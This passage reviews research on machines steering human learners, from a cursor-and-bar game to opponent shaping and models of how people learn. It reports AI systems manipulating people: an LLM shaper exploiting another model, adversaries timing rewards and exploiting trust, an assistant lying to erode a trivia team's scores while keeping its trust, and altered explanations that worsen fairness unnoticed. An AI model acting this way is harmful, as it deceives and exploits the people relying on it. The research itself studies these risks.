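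Suppose the person finds the smallest bar in every trial. At a slope of 1 the exact gradient is 0.06, so the next slope is 1 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.88. The person's best position moves from 0.2 to about 0.161. The next three pairs use slopes of 0.77, 0.68 and 0.61, and the tenth pair uses 0.47. Each correction is smaller than the last because the machine's cost flattens as the slope approaches 5/11.

A participant sees none of this because the policy stays fixed within each trial, as in Experiment 2. As the slope falls from 1 to 5/11, the person's lowest possible cost rises from 0.08 to 0.096, which makes the shortest available bar only about 10% taller on the display's square-root scale. That change would be hard to notice over nearly seven minutes of play, especially with a new starting position in every trial.

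### How close the participants came

The cursor and hidden number started near 0.2 and moved close to 0. The machine's cost fell below its starting value of 0.02 (t = −6.3). In the final round, neither the average cursor position (P = 0.07) nor the average hidden number (P = 0.06) differed significantly from 0. The machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum of 0 (P = 0.07), and its gradient estimates did not differ significantly from the theoretical values in any round.

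Those results are weak evidence that the machine reached its optimum. Its cost can't go below zero, so any variation between participants puts the average above zero, and a test with enough data would detect the difference. The size of the difference is more informative, and the reported effect size for cost was 0.6 standard deviations, which is not negligible.

The preprint's statistics for Experiment 3 are also inconsistent. Chasnov and colleagues report 20 participants and 19 degrees of freedom for each test. In tests of this kind, t divided by the effect size is roughly the square root of the number of participants. That ratio is about 4.4 in Experiment 2, as expected for 20 people, but about 3 in Experiment 3, which suggests nine or ten. The P values also fit ten people. With 20, a t of 2.1 would give P ≈ 0.05, but the table lists 0.07 and 0.06 for the two actions. The analysis may have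 left out half the participants, or the table may contain an error. Either way, a full sample of 20 with the same effect sizes would probably have shown that the final positions and costs still differed from the optimum.

By the last round, the machine's slopes were well below 1 but still clearly above their target of 5/11 (P = 0.01). The preprint also reports that the slope of the person's policy differed from the predicted 1/7. The person's slopes show no variation at the start, so they seem to have been calculated from the machine's, and the two results are probably the same miss reported twice.

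The machine's cost can be close to zero even when its slope is still inaccurate. When the slope is near 5/11, the cost is about 0.09 times the square of the error in the slope. A slope that is too high by 0.05 therefore adds only 0.0002 to the cost, about 1% of the machine's initial cost.

The slopes may have ended above the target simply because ten rounds were too few. Even with perfect play and exact gradients, the final slope would be 0.47. Unsteady play could push it higher still, because the same scatter in cursor positions adds less to the machine's cost when the slope is closer to 1. Chasnov suggests instead that estimating a non-linear gradient introduced bias. But that bias seems to act in the wrong direction, since with Δ = 0.1, the value in the team's simulation, it would take the slope below the target, to about 0.43 in the last round.

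### Other starting points, targets and costs

In one variant with 20 participants, the machine started with a slope of 0, so the hidden number initially did not depend on the cursor. The person's best position was then left of centre instead of right. From the fifth pair of trials onwards, the middle half of participants' positions included the machine's optimum. The slopes also reached the predicted value. Exact gradient steps from this starting point would bring the slope to 0.446 by the tenth pair, closer to 5/11 than the 0.474 they reach from a slope of 1. This fits the idea that the main experiment stopped too soon.

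Another variant tested nine of the machine's ideal points as targets, with h and m each set to −0.1, 0 or 0.1. By the eighth pair, the middle half of positions included the target. Only 18 people took part, or two per target if the team divided them equally. The required slopes range from 0 to 5/7. The point (−0.1, 0.1) needs a slope of 0 because it lies on the person's best-response line, so the machine could reach it with a fixed number.

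Chasnov and colleagues present this variant as showing that the machine can steer people to any point where the outcome is stable. They tested that claim narrowly, with nine targets within 0.1 of the centre of a window that runs from −1 to 1. For straight-line policies, the theory also rules out some points, such as (0.3, 0.843).

The team then changed the person's cost to

c_H = 1 − 2(1 − h)^0.175 (h + 1.1m)^0.5,

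a form that economists use to model production and preferences. The machine's cost was the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5), so only the person's cost was non-quadratic. If the hidden number stayed at 0.5, the person's best cursor position would be about 0.60. To bring it to 0.5, the machine needs a slope of about −0.24, so that the hidden number falls as the cursor moves right. Twenty participants again moved to the machine's optimum. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on the particular formula in the main experiment, or on a policy that moves the hidden number in the same direction as the cursor.

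### What the person pays

The preprint describes the machine's gain as coming "at the human's expense". Whether it does depends on what the machine would otherwise have done.

| Outcome | Person's cost (computed) | Machine's cost (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's ideal | 0 | 0.185 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Hidden number fixed at 0 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
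| Reverse Stackelberg | 0.096 | 0 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Nash | 0.144 | 0.020 |

In Experiment 3, the person's cost rose by a fifth, from 0.08 at the start, when the machine copied the cursor, to 0.096. That is still a third lower than the person's cost at the Nash point. A machine that commits to the right policy leaves both players better off than one that leads with a fixed action.

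None of these is the obvious baseline. A designer replacing a slow learner could fairly say that the steering machine helps the person, but someone used to a machine that copied them would be right to say that it made things worse. A machine meant to assist the person could have held the hidden number at 0.7 and let them reduce their cost to zero, which is better for them than any other outcome in the table.

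Chasnov and colleagues note that, of the outcomes people reached in the experiments, only the machine's optimum is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can do better without making the other worse off. That doesn't make it fair, since any outcome that gives one player exactly what suits it best is Pareto-optimal, including the person's ideal point. Whether the steering wrongs the person is a separate question from how much worse off it leaves them.

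### Shaping how another agent learns

In Experiment 3, the machine gave the person 20 seconds to adapt to each policy, then measured the result. Opponent shaping is a related approach in research on artificial agents, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns. The "opponent" is the other player, whose goals may partly agree with the agent's.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method usually known as LOLA. They describe each agent's policy by a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. The expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, treats the other agent's parameters as fixed and updates its own by

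θ₁⁺ = θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁.

Here δ is the step size, and ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changes to θ₁ increase V₁ fastest. A LOLA agent looks one step further. It assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive learning step, η∇₂V₂, and chooses its own parameters to do well after that step. The resulting rule is

θ₁⁺ = θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the opponent's parameters affect agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's parameters alter the opponent's learning step. If agent 1 can't influence that step, or has nothing to gain from doing so, the extra term disappears and agent 1 learns naively.

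*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) writes the same idea in terms of losses, which correspond to costs. In the bar game, with the hidden number as the machine's only parameter, the rule becomes

m⁺ = m − α[(m − h) + (η/3)(2h − m)].

If η = 1, a single learning step takes the person to their best response. The two players then settle at (−0.16, −0.08), the machine-led Stackelberg point. The machine therefore gains no more by anticipating the person's learning than by leading with a fixed number. To do better, it must be able to learn a policy.

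### What shaping achieved among artificial agents

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent that Foerster and colleagues tested learned a policy with five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating on the first move and after each possible result of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 per round, and mutual betrayal gave −2.

Two naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant betrayal. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. They learned to play tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

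When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. In the bar game, the steered person is also better off than at the Nash point, but there the person's cost falls by more than the machine's.

LOLA needs much more information than the machine in Experiment 3. The basic version uses the opponent's parameters and payoff function to calculate its next step. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the parameters from the opponent's behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which each of two agents scores a point for collecting any coin but loses two points whenever the other collects a coin of its colour. With the opponent's true parameters, LOLA agents chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about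 60%.

A LOLA agent also assumes that its opponent learns naively, even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later attempts to correct LOLA's assumptions or make its learning more stable.

### Language models as shapers

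LOLA is hard to apply to language models because it relies on second derivatives, which are difficult to estimate for models that large. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead used a method that learns from the results of play. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, played games of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its parameters after each game, while the shaper updated only after five games, so its training rewarded moves for their effect on the opponent's learning. The shaper's prompt included the latest moves and a running count of each combination of moves played so far.

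In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent often cooperated at first. The shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it again. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past moves did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

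This goes further than the bar game, because the exploited language model learned a policy that earned almost nothing when it could have earned at least 1 point per round by always betraying. By contrast, participants in Experiment 3 had no better cursor position than the one the machine was steering them towards. The bar game shows that a machine can steer people who respond well to its policy, but not that it can teach them to act against their own interests.

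The same method helped players coordinate. In the stag hunt, both players earn most if they hunt a stag together, but either can hunt a hare for a smaller, certain reward. Ordinary pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The opponent's average rose from 1 to 2.86, although its own payoffs stayed the same. The effect of shaping on the other player thus depends heavily on the goal the shaper's designers choose.

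Neither the LOLA experiments nor these tests on language models included people. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in games with two choices per player and no conversation. Their agents trained over thousands of moves against opponents whose learning rule the researchers had set, whereas people may change their approach mid-game or get bored. Experiment 3 is more informative about steering people because its machine worked with human responses and needed only 20 short trials.

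### How far the steering result might extend

Because the machine never used the formula for the person's cost, the same method could in principle steer someone whose preferences nobody has written down. It would still work only if those preferences stayed stable from one trial to the next and the person settled on a good response before the machine measured it. For example, someone trying to reduce fatigue might become more tired during the second trial, and the method would then wrongly attribute the effect of fatigue to the machine's new slope.

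The participants' pay was fixed, so they also had little at stake, and the game gave them no way to switch the machine off or choose another. A person spending money or physical effort would have more reason to leave, and the machine would have to take that into account. A policy that looked best over seven minutes might lose most of its users within a month.

In theory, the machine can still steer a person when each player controls more actions. It can cancel the person's reasons to move away from the machine's ideal point, provided its actions affect the person's cost there and the point is a true minimum for the person under the policy. Finding the right policy takes much longer, though. If each player controls ten numbers, a linear policy has 100 slopes. Testing each slope separately would take 101 trials of 20 seconds, or about 34 minutes, for a single update. Changing many slopes at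 once would save time but give noisier estimates.

It's less clear how much the result depends on hiding the machine's input. Within a single trial, the best cursor position would be the same even if the participant could see the hidden number and knew the policy. But a participant who knew that the machine was adjusting its slope between trials might accept a taller bar for a while to influence the next policy. Experiment 3 gave people almost no chance to discover this adjustment, so it provides little evidence about how well steering works on someone who knows it is happening.

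## Training a machine on a model of how people learn

In Experiment 3 of the bar game, the machine learned to steer each participant by trying out policies on that participant. A machine can instead complete its training on a simulated person before it interacts with a real one.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this approach in three games. They call the trained program an adversary, even when its goal is to help. During a game, the adversary follows a policy that responds to what the person has done so far, but it has no learning rule, so only the person is still learning.

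### Building the simulated person

The simulated person is a recurrent neural network, a program that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. After each trial, the network takes in the person's last action and its result, updates the summary, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to records of people playing an ordinary version of each game. The fitting minimised

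L = −Σ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action the person actually took. The sum runs over every trial by every person. An action that the network considered 80% likely adds 0.22 to the total, and one it considered 20% likely adds 1.61, so fitting pushes the network towards predictions that match what people did.

The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The adversary controlled what an experimenter normally sets, such as which choices are rewarded. It earned its own reward when the simulated person did what the designers wanted. In the two-option task, training ran for up to 900,000 iterations, far more than volunteers could have completed.

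When real people took over, the network stopped making choices and used each person's actions to update its summary. The adversary then used that summary to select what should happen next.

### Two options with equal rewards

In the first game, participants chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiling face meant they had won a cent and a sad face meant they had not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, but participants saw the result only for the square they picked. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. It aimed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

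Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on artificial players that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a network to 1,000 of these players and trained an adversary on the network. The network chose the target 73.8% of the time and the original players chose it 73.4% of the time, so the adversary worked almost as well on the players as on the network.

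For the human version, the team fitted the network to published data from 484 people. They then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest (P < 0.001). The simulated person had chosen it on 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may explain some of the gap.

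The adversary produced this preference by timing the rewards. A reward counted towards the 25 even if the participant never collected it. In simulations, the adversary tended to assign the target's rewards when the person was likely to collect them and the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them.

Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If the rewards were placed at random, about a quarter of the person's choices of each square would earn one. But if most of the other square's rewards fall on trials when the person chooses the target, the person might find only three in 30 attempts, and the other square would seem to be rewarded only a tenth of the time. The person would be learning sensibly from misleading results about the two squares.

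Someone who chose the target on all 100 trials would collect exactly 25 rewards, the same as the average for guessing. Steering a person toward the target therefore does not necessarily leave them worse off than choosing at random, though it can stop them from finding a better strategy.

The 50% baseline is also easy to beat. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a simple reward schedule written by hand on a comparable group, so their experiment can't show how much of the 20-point shift required a neural network. The competition that supplied the task provides better evidence.

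### Choice engineering

Dan and Loewenstein designed the two-option task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to compare two ways of influencing people. Choice architecture relies on general psychological principles, such as the importance of first impressions. Choice engineering uses a mathematical model that predicts how likely a person is to make each choice.

A choice architect might put all of the target's rewards at the beginning and all of the other option's rewards at the end. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, this led a Q-learning player to choose the target 55% of the time. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the rewards in advance, and searching them with the correct model of the player raised the figure to 64%. A program that also adjusted the rewards in response to the player's choices reached 70%.

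Dan and Loewenstein then invited other researchers to submit schedules for a test on real people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports the results for 3,521 participants, each of whom played against one submitted algorithm. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote their own entry by hand, without a fitted model of behaviour. It was based on the theory that people are drawn to regularity, so the target gave rewards in a pattern that participants could follow as long as they kept choosing it.

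Participants facing this algorithm chose the target on 69.8% of trials, almost the same rate as in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment. The algorithm beat every other entry, including a schedule fixed in advance that did about five percentage points worse. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an algorithm based on a good idea about psychology can work about as well in this task as a network trained on data from hundreds of people.

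The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), drew a different conclusion. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The competition had one track for fixed schedules and another for programs that reacted to participants, and the two conclusions may be about success in different tracks. If so, the disagreement is partly about whether reacting to a person matters more than having an accurate model of them.

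Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also looked at how the preference affected people's rewards. Among people facing their algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents. The algorithm may not have caused all of this difference, since people who explore more might both earn more and develop weaker preferences.

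### Causing mistakes without seeing the person

Dezfouli and colleagues' second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, participants had to press the space bar if they saw a "go" shape and do nothing if they saw a "no-go" shape. Go shapes appeared on 90% of the trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause as many errors as possible.

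This adversary received no information about how a participant was responding, so it had to find an order that would work on people in general. The team fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others.

Participants made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order of the shapes, about 23% more than the 9.5 they made with a random order (P < 0.001). The adversary put more no-go shapes towards the end, when people in the original data had been more likely to press the bar by mistake. It didn't put them all there, probably because people would then have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

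The analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. If the adversary pushed some participants over that limit, the reported effect would be too small. But the two groups took part at different stages of the research, so some of the difference could come from who signed up.

### A trust game with two different goals

The third game was a ten-round version of the trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send any number of them to the program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program chose how much of the tripled amount to return. Each unit was worth one cent to the participant.

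Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 232 people who had played against a program that returned random shares. People generally sent more after receiving a larger share in the previous round. The team used the same network to train two adversaries. One was trained to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and played against 209 people. The other was trained to make the two players' total earnings equal and played against 155.

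The profit-seeking adversary earned more than the random program or the fair adversary. It began by returning large shares, cut them sharply once people were sending more, and returned nothing in the final round. The fair adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than the other two programs. Both differences were significant (P < 0.001). The two adversaries each did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

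The fair adversary could not simply split whatever it received. If the participant sends x units and the program returns y, the participant ends the round with 20 − x + y and the program with 3x − y. These are equal when

y = 2x − 10.

If the participant sends 10 units, the program must return 10 of the 30 it receives for each to end with 20. If the participant sends all 20, the program must return half of the 60 for each to end with 30. If the participant sends fewer than five, no repayment can make the round equal, because the participant has kept more than the program received. The adversary therefore had to encourage larger transfers before it could equalize earnings, and it did so with generous early repayments.

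The fair adversary's training score measured only the final gap in earnings. Ending with 15 units each would have scored as well as ending with 30 each, so the score did not directly reward raising both players' earnings.

In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency behind the work, Dezfouli said the implications were "potentially quite staggering", but the experiments involved small sums, short sessions and narrow sets of choices. The success of one method in three quite different games supports his concern better than the size of any single effect does.

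### Misleading a team

People who receive advice from a machine have to learn how far to trust it. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could use a model of how people learn this to harm a team. In the study, 75 university students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three with an AI assistant.

In each round, the students answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed what to do. Each student then divided influence points among the four players, including the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to players with the correct answer, so a team did well by working out whom to trust.

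For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it chose in each round whether to give a right or wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score. A wrong answer could hurt the score immediately, but it also risked losing the students' trust and the chance to do more damage later.

Twelve teams faced an assistant that used a cognitive model, a short formula based on psychological research. It represents trust as a random quantity with the distribution

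Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f),

where n_s and n_f count the successes and failures a person has seen, and the two weights set how strongly each kind of result affects trust. The average of this distribution is (1 + w_s n_s)/(2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f). If both weights are 1, an assistant with seven successes and three failures has an average trust of 8/12, or about 0.67, and one more failure lowers it to about 0.62. The other 13 teams faced an assistant that used a small neural network fitted to how earlier players had assigned their points.

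Scores fell with both assistants, but the drop was significant only for the one that used the neural network (P < 0.01, versus P = 0.12 for the cognitive model). The difference between the two assistants was also significant (P < 0.05). The neural network had also predicted people's allocations more accurately, which fits the idea that a better model of people makes a more effective adversary.

The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the model, though. The assistant with the cognitive model planned over the whole game and tried to increase the difference between the team's scores with and without it. The one with the neural network looked only five rounds ahead and tried to lower the score. Musaffar and colleagues measured harm by comparing later rounds with earlier ones, without control teams whose assistant stayed at 75% accuracy throughout or gave extra wrong answers at random. Some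 of the fall in scores could therefore reflect tiredness, and an assistant that was merely worse at trivia would also have lowered them.

Teams gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as it made more mistakes, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that they did so too late to prevent significant harm. The students learned the correct answer after every round, but people who ask a machine for medical or legal advice may not find out for months, if ever, whether it was right.

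### Changing the explanation

An adviser can influence a decision by changing how it explains its recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin changed only the explanation. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each case, they saw an AI system's recommendation and scores that supposedly showed how much each detail had contributed to it.

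Li and Yin first fitted a neural network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. The networks predicted decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time. A program then searched for scores that the network predicted would lead people to a chosen decision. The scores still had to support the AI's original recommendation, but they no longer had to reflect how the AI reached it.

In one version, the goal was to make decisions less fair to particular groups. Fairness here meant that people made each kind of mistake equally often for every group. For example, it would be unfair if people wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Compared with two standard methods of producing explanations, the altered scores significantly widened the gaps in error rates between groups in three of the four tasks. The effect in the toxicity task was weaker (P < 0.1).

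In another version, the program was meant to help people follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. Accuracy improved in three tasks but not for toxic texts, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones, whichever goal the program had. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. The ratings don't quite establish that, because each participant saw only one type of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. But someone using a real system would normally have nothing to compare it with either.

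This study differs from a co-adaptation game because participants made 15 separate judgments, and the network predicted individual decisions without tracking how a person's habits changed. But it suggests that a model can influence people without being especially accurate, at least when it can adjust many small details.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A machine trained on a simulation can exploit only the habits that the simulated person has. Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the two adversaries from their two-option task to test what happens when the simulation models the wrong kind of learner.

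| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Q-learning players | Q-learning players | 73.4% |
| Imitation of people | The same imitation | 76.4% |
| Imitation of people | 157 real people | 70% |
| Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learning players | 55.2% |
| Imitation of Q-learning players | Imitation of people | 58.1% |

With the wrong learner, most of the advantage over 50% disappeared. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, schedules built on the wrong model did even worse, at 52% to 53%, below the 55% for simply putting the target's rewards first. A designer with a poor model may therefore do better without one. All of these mismatched tests were simulations, so they don't show exactly how much influence a machine would lose over real people.

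A model can also fail after fitting the original data well. People in those data faced ordinary conditions, while an adversary creates unusual ones to steer people toward a target behaviour. The network must then predict what people do in situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error, and they kept their networks small partly to limit it. The drop from 76.4% to 70% suggests that it was not severe in their task, but people have more ways to depart from a model's predictions in a longer or less restricted game.

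Economists have found that people differ from simple reward-maximisers in systematic ways. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, used this theory to simulate games between people and AI systems. Programs played the people, valuing a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25x^0.88, so that a gain of 10 counted as about 7.6 and a loss of 10 as about −17.1.

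Waldner and colleagues found that an AI maximising its average reward had no clear advantage over these loss-averse simulated people in matching pennies or in Chicken, where both players suffer badly if neither backs down. Loss aversion might be expected to put the simulated human learner at a disadvantage, and the learner did do poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. They write that it is an open question whether this reflects a real competitive disadvantage.

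Small changes to the simulated person could change the outcome. In a one-round version of the stag hunt, the simulated person and the AI settled on the stag when the person's reference point followed their own or their opponent's recent payoffs, but on the hare when it came from the person's own estimates of future rewards. A designer who got this detail wrong would predict the wrong outcome, even with the correct payoffs and degree of loss aversion.

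The AI in these simulations had no model of its opponent, so the simulations do not directly test a machine that relies on a mistaken model. Waldner and colleagues also say they did not intend their framework to predict how people behave. Its results are more useful for finding assumptions to check with human players.

### Why the bar game needed no model

The machine in Experiment 3 could search while the participant played because it had only one number to adjust and could measure the effect of each adjustment within 40 seconds. The two-option task is much harder to learn this way because a reward on the tenth trial can affect a choice on the sixtieth, and a program can't erase a person's memory of the game and start again with a different sequence. It can, however, restart a simulated person as often as necessary. The trained adversary can then begin steering a new participant from the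 first few trials, without an obvious period of experimentation that might make the participant suspicious.

A drawback of this approach is that it depends on data from other people. Dezfouli and colleagues say their method suits settings where such data already exist, and they needed only records of ordinary play. Li and Yin argue for protecting records of how people interact with AI systems, because anyone who obtains them could build a similar model. Companies with enough users can also train directly on people's reactions, as developers do when they use feedback to train language models.

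A designer can combine the two approaches by testing an adversary on people, adding their responses to the data, refitting the simulated person and retraining the adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues propose this procedure for finding experimental conditions that produce a desired pattern of behaviour, and conjecture that it will often converge, but they did not test it. If the same people came back for each round, they would also learn about the machine, and the data from earlier rounds would describe people who had not yet encountered it.

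## Learning to serve a goal that only the person knows

In the bar game, a machine could help by holding the hidden number at 0.7, which would let the person shrink the bar to nothing. But 0.7 appears only in the person's cost function, which the machine doesn't have, so the machine has to reach the person's optimum without being told where it is. An exoskeleton that tries to save its wearer energy has the same problem, because it can track the wearer's movements but can't directly measure how tiring they are.

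### Why watching may not be enough

The usual approach is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. If people act to minimise a cost function, a program can search for one that would have produced their recorded actions. Researchers call this an inverse problem. Once the program has the cost function, it only needs to find the minimum.

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, warn that inverse problems can be hard to solve, sensitive to the data, or ill-posed. One way a problem can be ill-posed is that very different answers fit the evidence equally well. The bar game shows how this happens. The person's cost function can be rearranged as

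c_H = (h − m/3 + 2/15)²/2 + (8/45)(m − 0.7)².

Only the first term contains the cursor position, h. When the machine plays a fixed number, the person can bring the first term to zero but cannot change the second. Changing the 0.7 to −0.5 would not change the person's response to any fixed number, so a machine that played only fixed numbers could not learn which of the two the person would prefer.

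Doubling a person's cost function doesn't change their behaviour, so the function's scale can't be inferred from what they do. This ambiguity is harmless because the function's minimum stays in the same place. Ambiguity can also arise from good performance. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* explains that some earlier robot controllers could not identify a person's cost once the person was doing the task well, because there were no errors left to learn from.

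### Assistance games

The general formulation of this problem is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which a person and an agent pursue a shared reward that the agent doesn't know at first. Teaching, learning and communication then become part of their joint decision problem.

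In an assistance game the person is a player, whereas ordinary inverse methods treat the person as a source of data. The person may exaggerate a movement to make a preference obvious, or do something slowly so that the machine can follow. The machine also has reasons to ask a question, or to try something small and see how the person reacts, before doing anything that would have bad consequences if its guess about the goal were wrong.

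The game Isa and colleagues studied is a narrow case of this. Both players have the same cost function, only the person knows it, and they communicate only through their actions. The machine keeps a single best guess of the goal instead of a probability distribution over possible goals. It also assumes that the person is responding as well as possible to its current policy, not trying to teach it.

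### Two slopes and a guess

The algorithm skips the cost function and searches directly for its lowest point. The machine keeps a guess, (ĥ, m̂), at the person's ideal pair of actions. In each trial it follows the policy

m = L(h − ĥ) + m̂,

which is a straight line of slope L through the guess. Each round has one trial with slope L and another with slope L + Δ. Call the person's action in the first trial h′ and the machine's action in the second m″. The new guess is

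ĥ⁺ = h′

m̂⁺ = m̂ + α(m″ − m̂),

where α sets how far m̂ moves towards m″.

Isa and colleagues used L = 0, Δ = 1 and α = 1. With a slope of 0, the machine holds its action at m̂ and records where the person goes. With a slope of 1, its action moves one unit for every unit the person moves. Someone who would be better off with a higher machine action can therefore raise it by increasing their own, and the machine then uses the value where they leave it as its next m̂.

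The experiments used the cost c = h²/2 + m²/2, which is lowest at (0, 0). In the trial with a slope of 0, the person's best action is 0 whatever the machine does, so ĥ becomes 0 at once. In the trial with a slope of 1, the person minimises

h²/2 + (h − ĥ + m̂)²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = (ĥ − m̂)/2. The machine's action is then (m̂ − ĥ)/2, which becomes the new m̂.

Suppose the first guess is (0.4, −0.5). After one round it is (0, −0.45). Since ĥ has reached its target, each later round halves m̂, to −0.225, then about −0.113. After ten rounds m̂ is within 0.001 of zero. How much the first round helps depends on the initial guess. A guess of (0.4, 0.4) reaches the optimum in that round, while (0.4, −0.4) leaves m̂ unchanged.

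The guess stops changing only when the person picks the same action, ĥ, in both trials. In the trial with a slope of 0, a small movement by the person then makes no difference to the cost. In the other trial, the same movement also shifts the machine's action, and the two changes together make no difference either. Shifting the machine's action alone must therefore make no difference. If the cost is a smooth bowl, only its lowest point meets both conditions. The argument doesn't depend on the particular formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the guess will reach that point.

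### The same algorithm in the bar game

The algorithm, applied to the bar game with the person's cost as the shared cost, finds the 0.7 that could not be found with fixed numbers. Suppose its first guess is the Nash point, (−0.2, −0.2). With a slope of 0, the hidden number stays at −0.2 and the person settles at −0.2. With a slope of 1, the policy is m = h, so the machine again copies the person. The person moves to 0.2 and the hidden number moves with them, so the next guess is (−0.2, 0.2).

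| Round | ĥ | m̂ | Person's cost at the guess (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.144 |
| 1 | −0.200 | 0.200 | 0.053 |
| 2 | −0.067 | 0.533 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.700 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.746 | 0.0005 |

The guess overshoots slightly and spirals in towards (0.1, 0.7), and the error shrinks to a little over half its size in a typical round. Isa and colleagues mention that pilot experiments with the bar game's quadratic costs also converged, but they don't report the data.

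The guess doesn't always converge. The cost h²/2 + m²/5 − 3hm/5 also has a single lowest point at (0, 0), but with the settings from the experiments, the guess would spiral outwards by about 10% a round because the person's best action depends too strongly on the machine's. Setting α to 0.5 would make it converge. A machine without access to the cost can't calculate in advance which α is safe, although it could check whether its guesses were settling down. Isa and colleagues leave the task of finding conditions that guarantee convergence for future work.

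### What 140 people did

Participants recruited through Prolific saw a black circle, whose radius showed the cost, and an instruction to keep it as small as possible. In the basic version, the person and the program each controlled one number. Isa and colleagues chose eight starting guesses, equally spaced on a circle of radius 0.65 around the optimum, and assigned each guess to ten people. Each person played ten rounds of two 10-second trials. The program averaged the last five seconds of each trial to calculate the next guess.

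From all eight starting points, the machine's median guess moved quickly to the person's optimum, and the cost fell towards zero. The paths closely matched those in a simulation where the person always responds perfectly.

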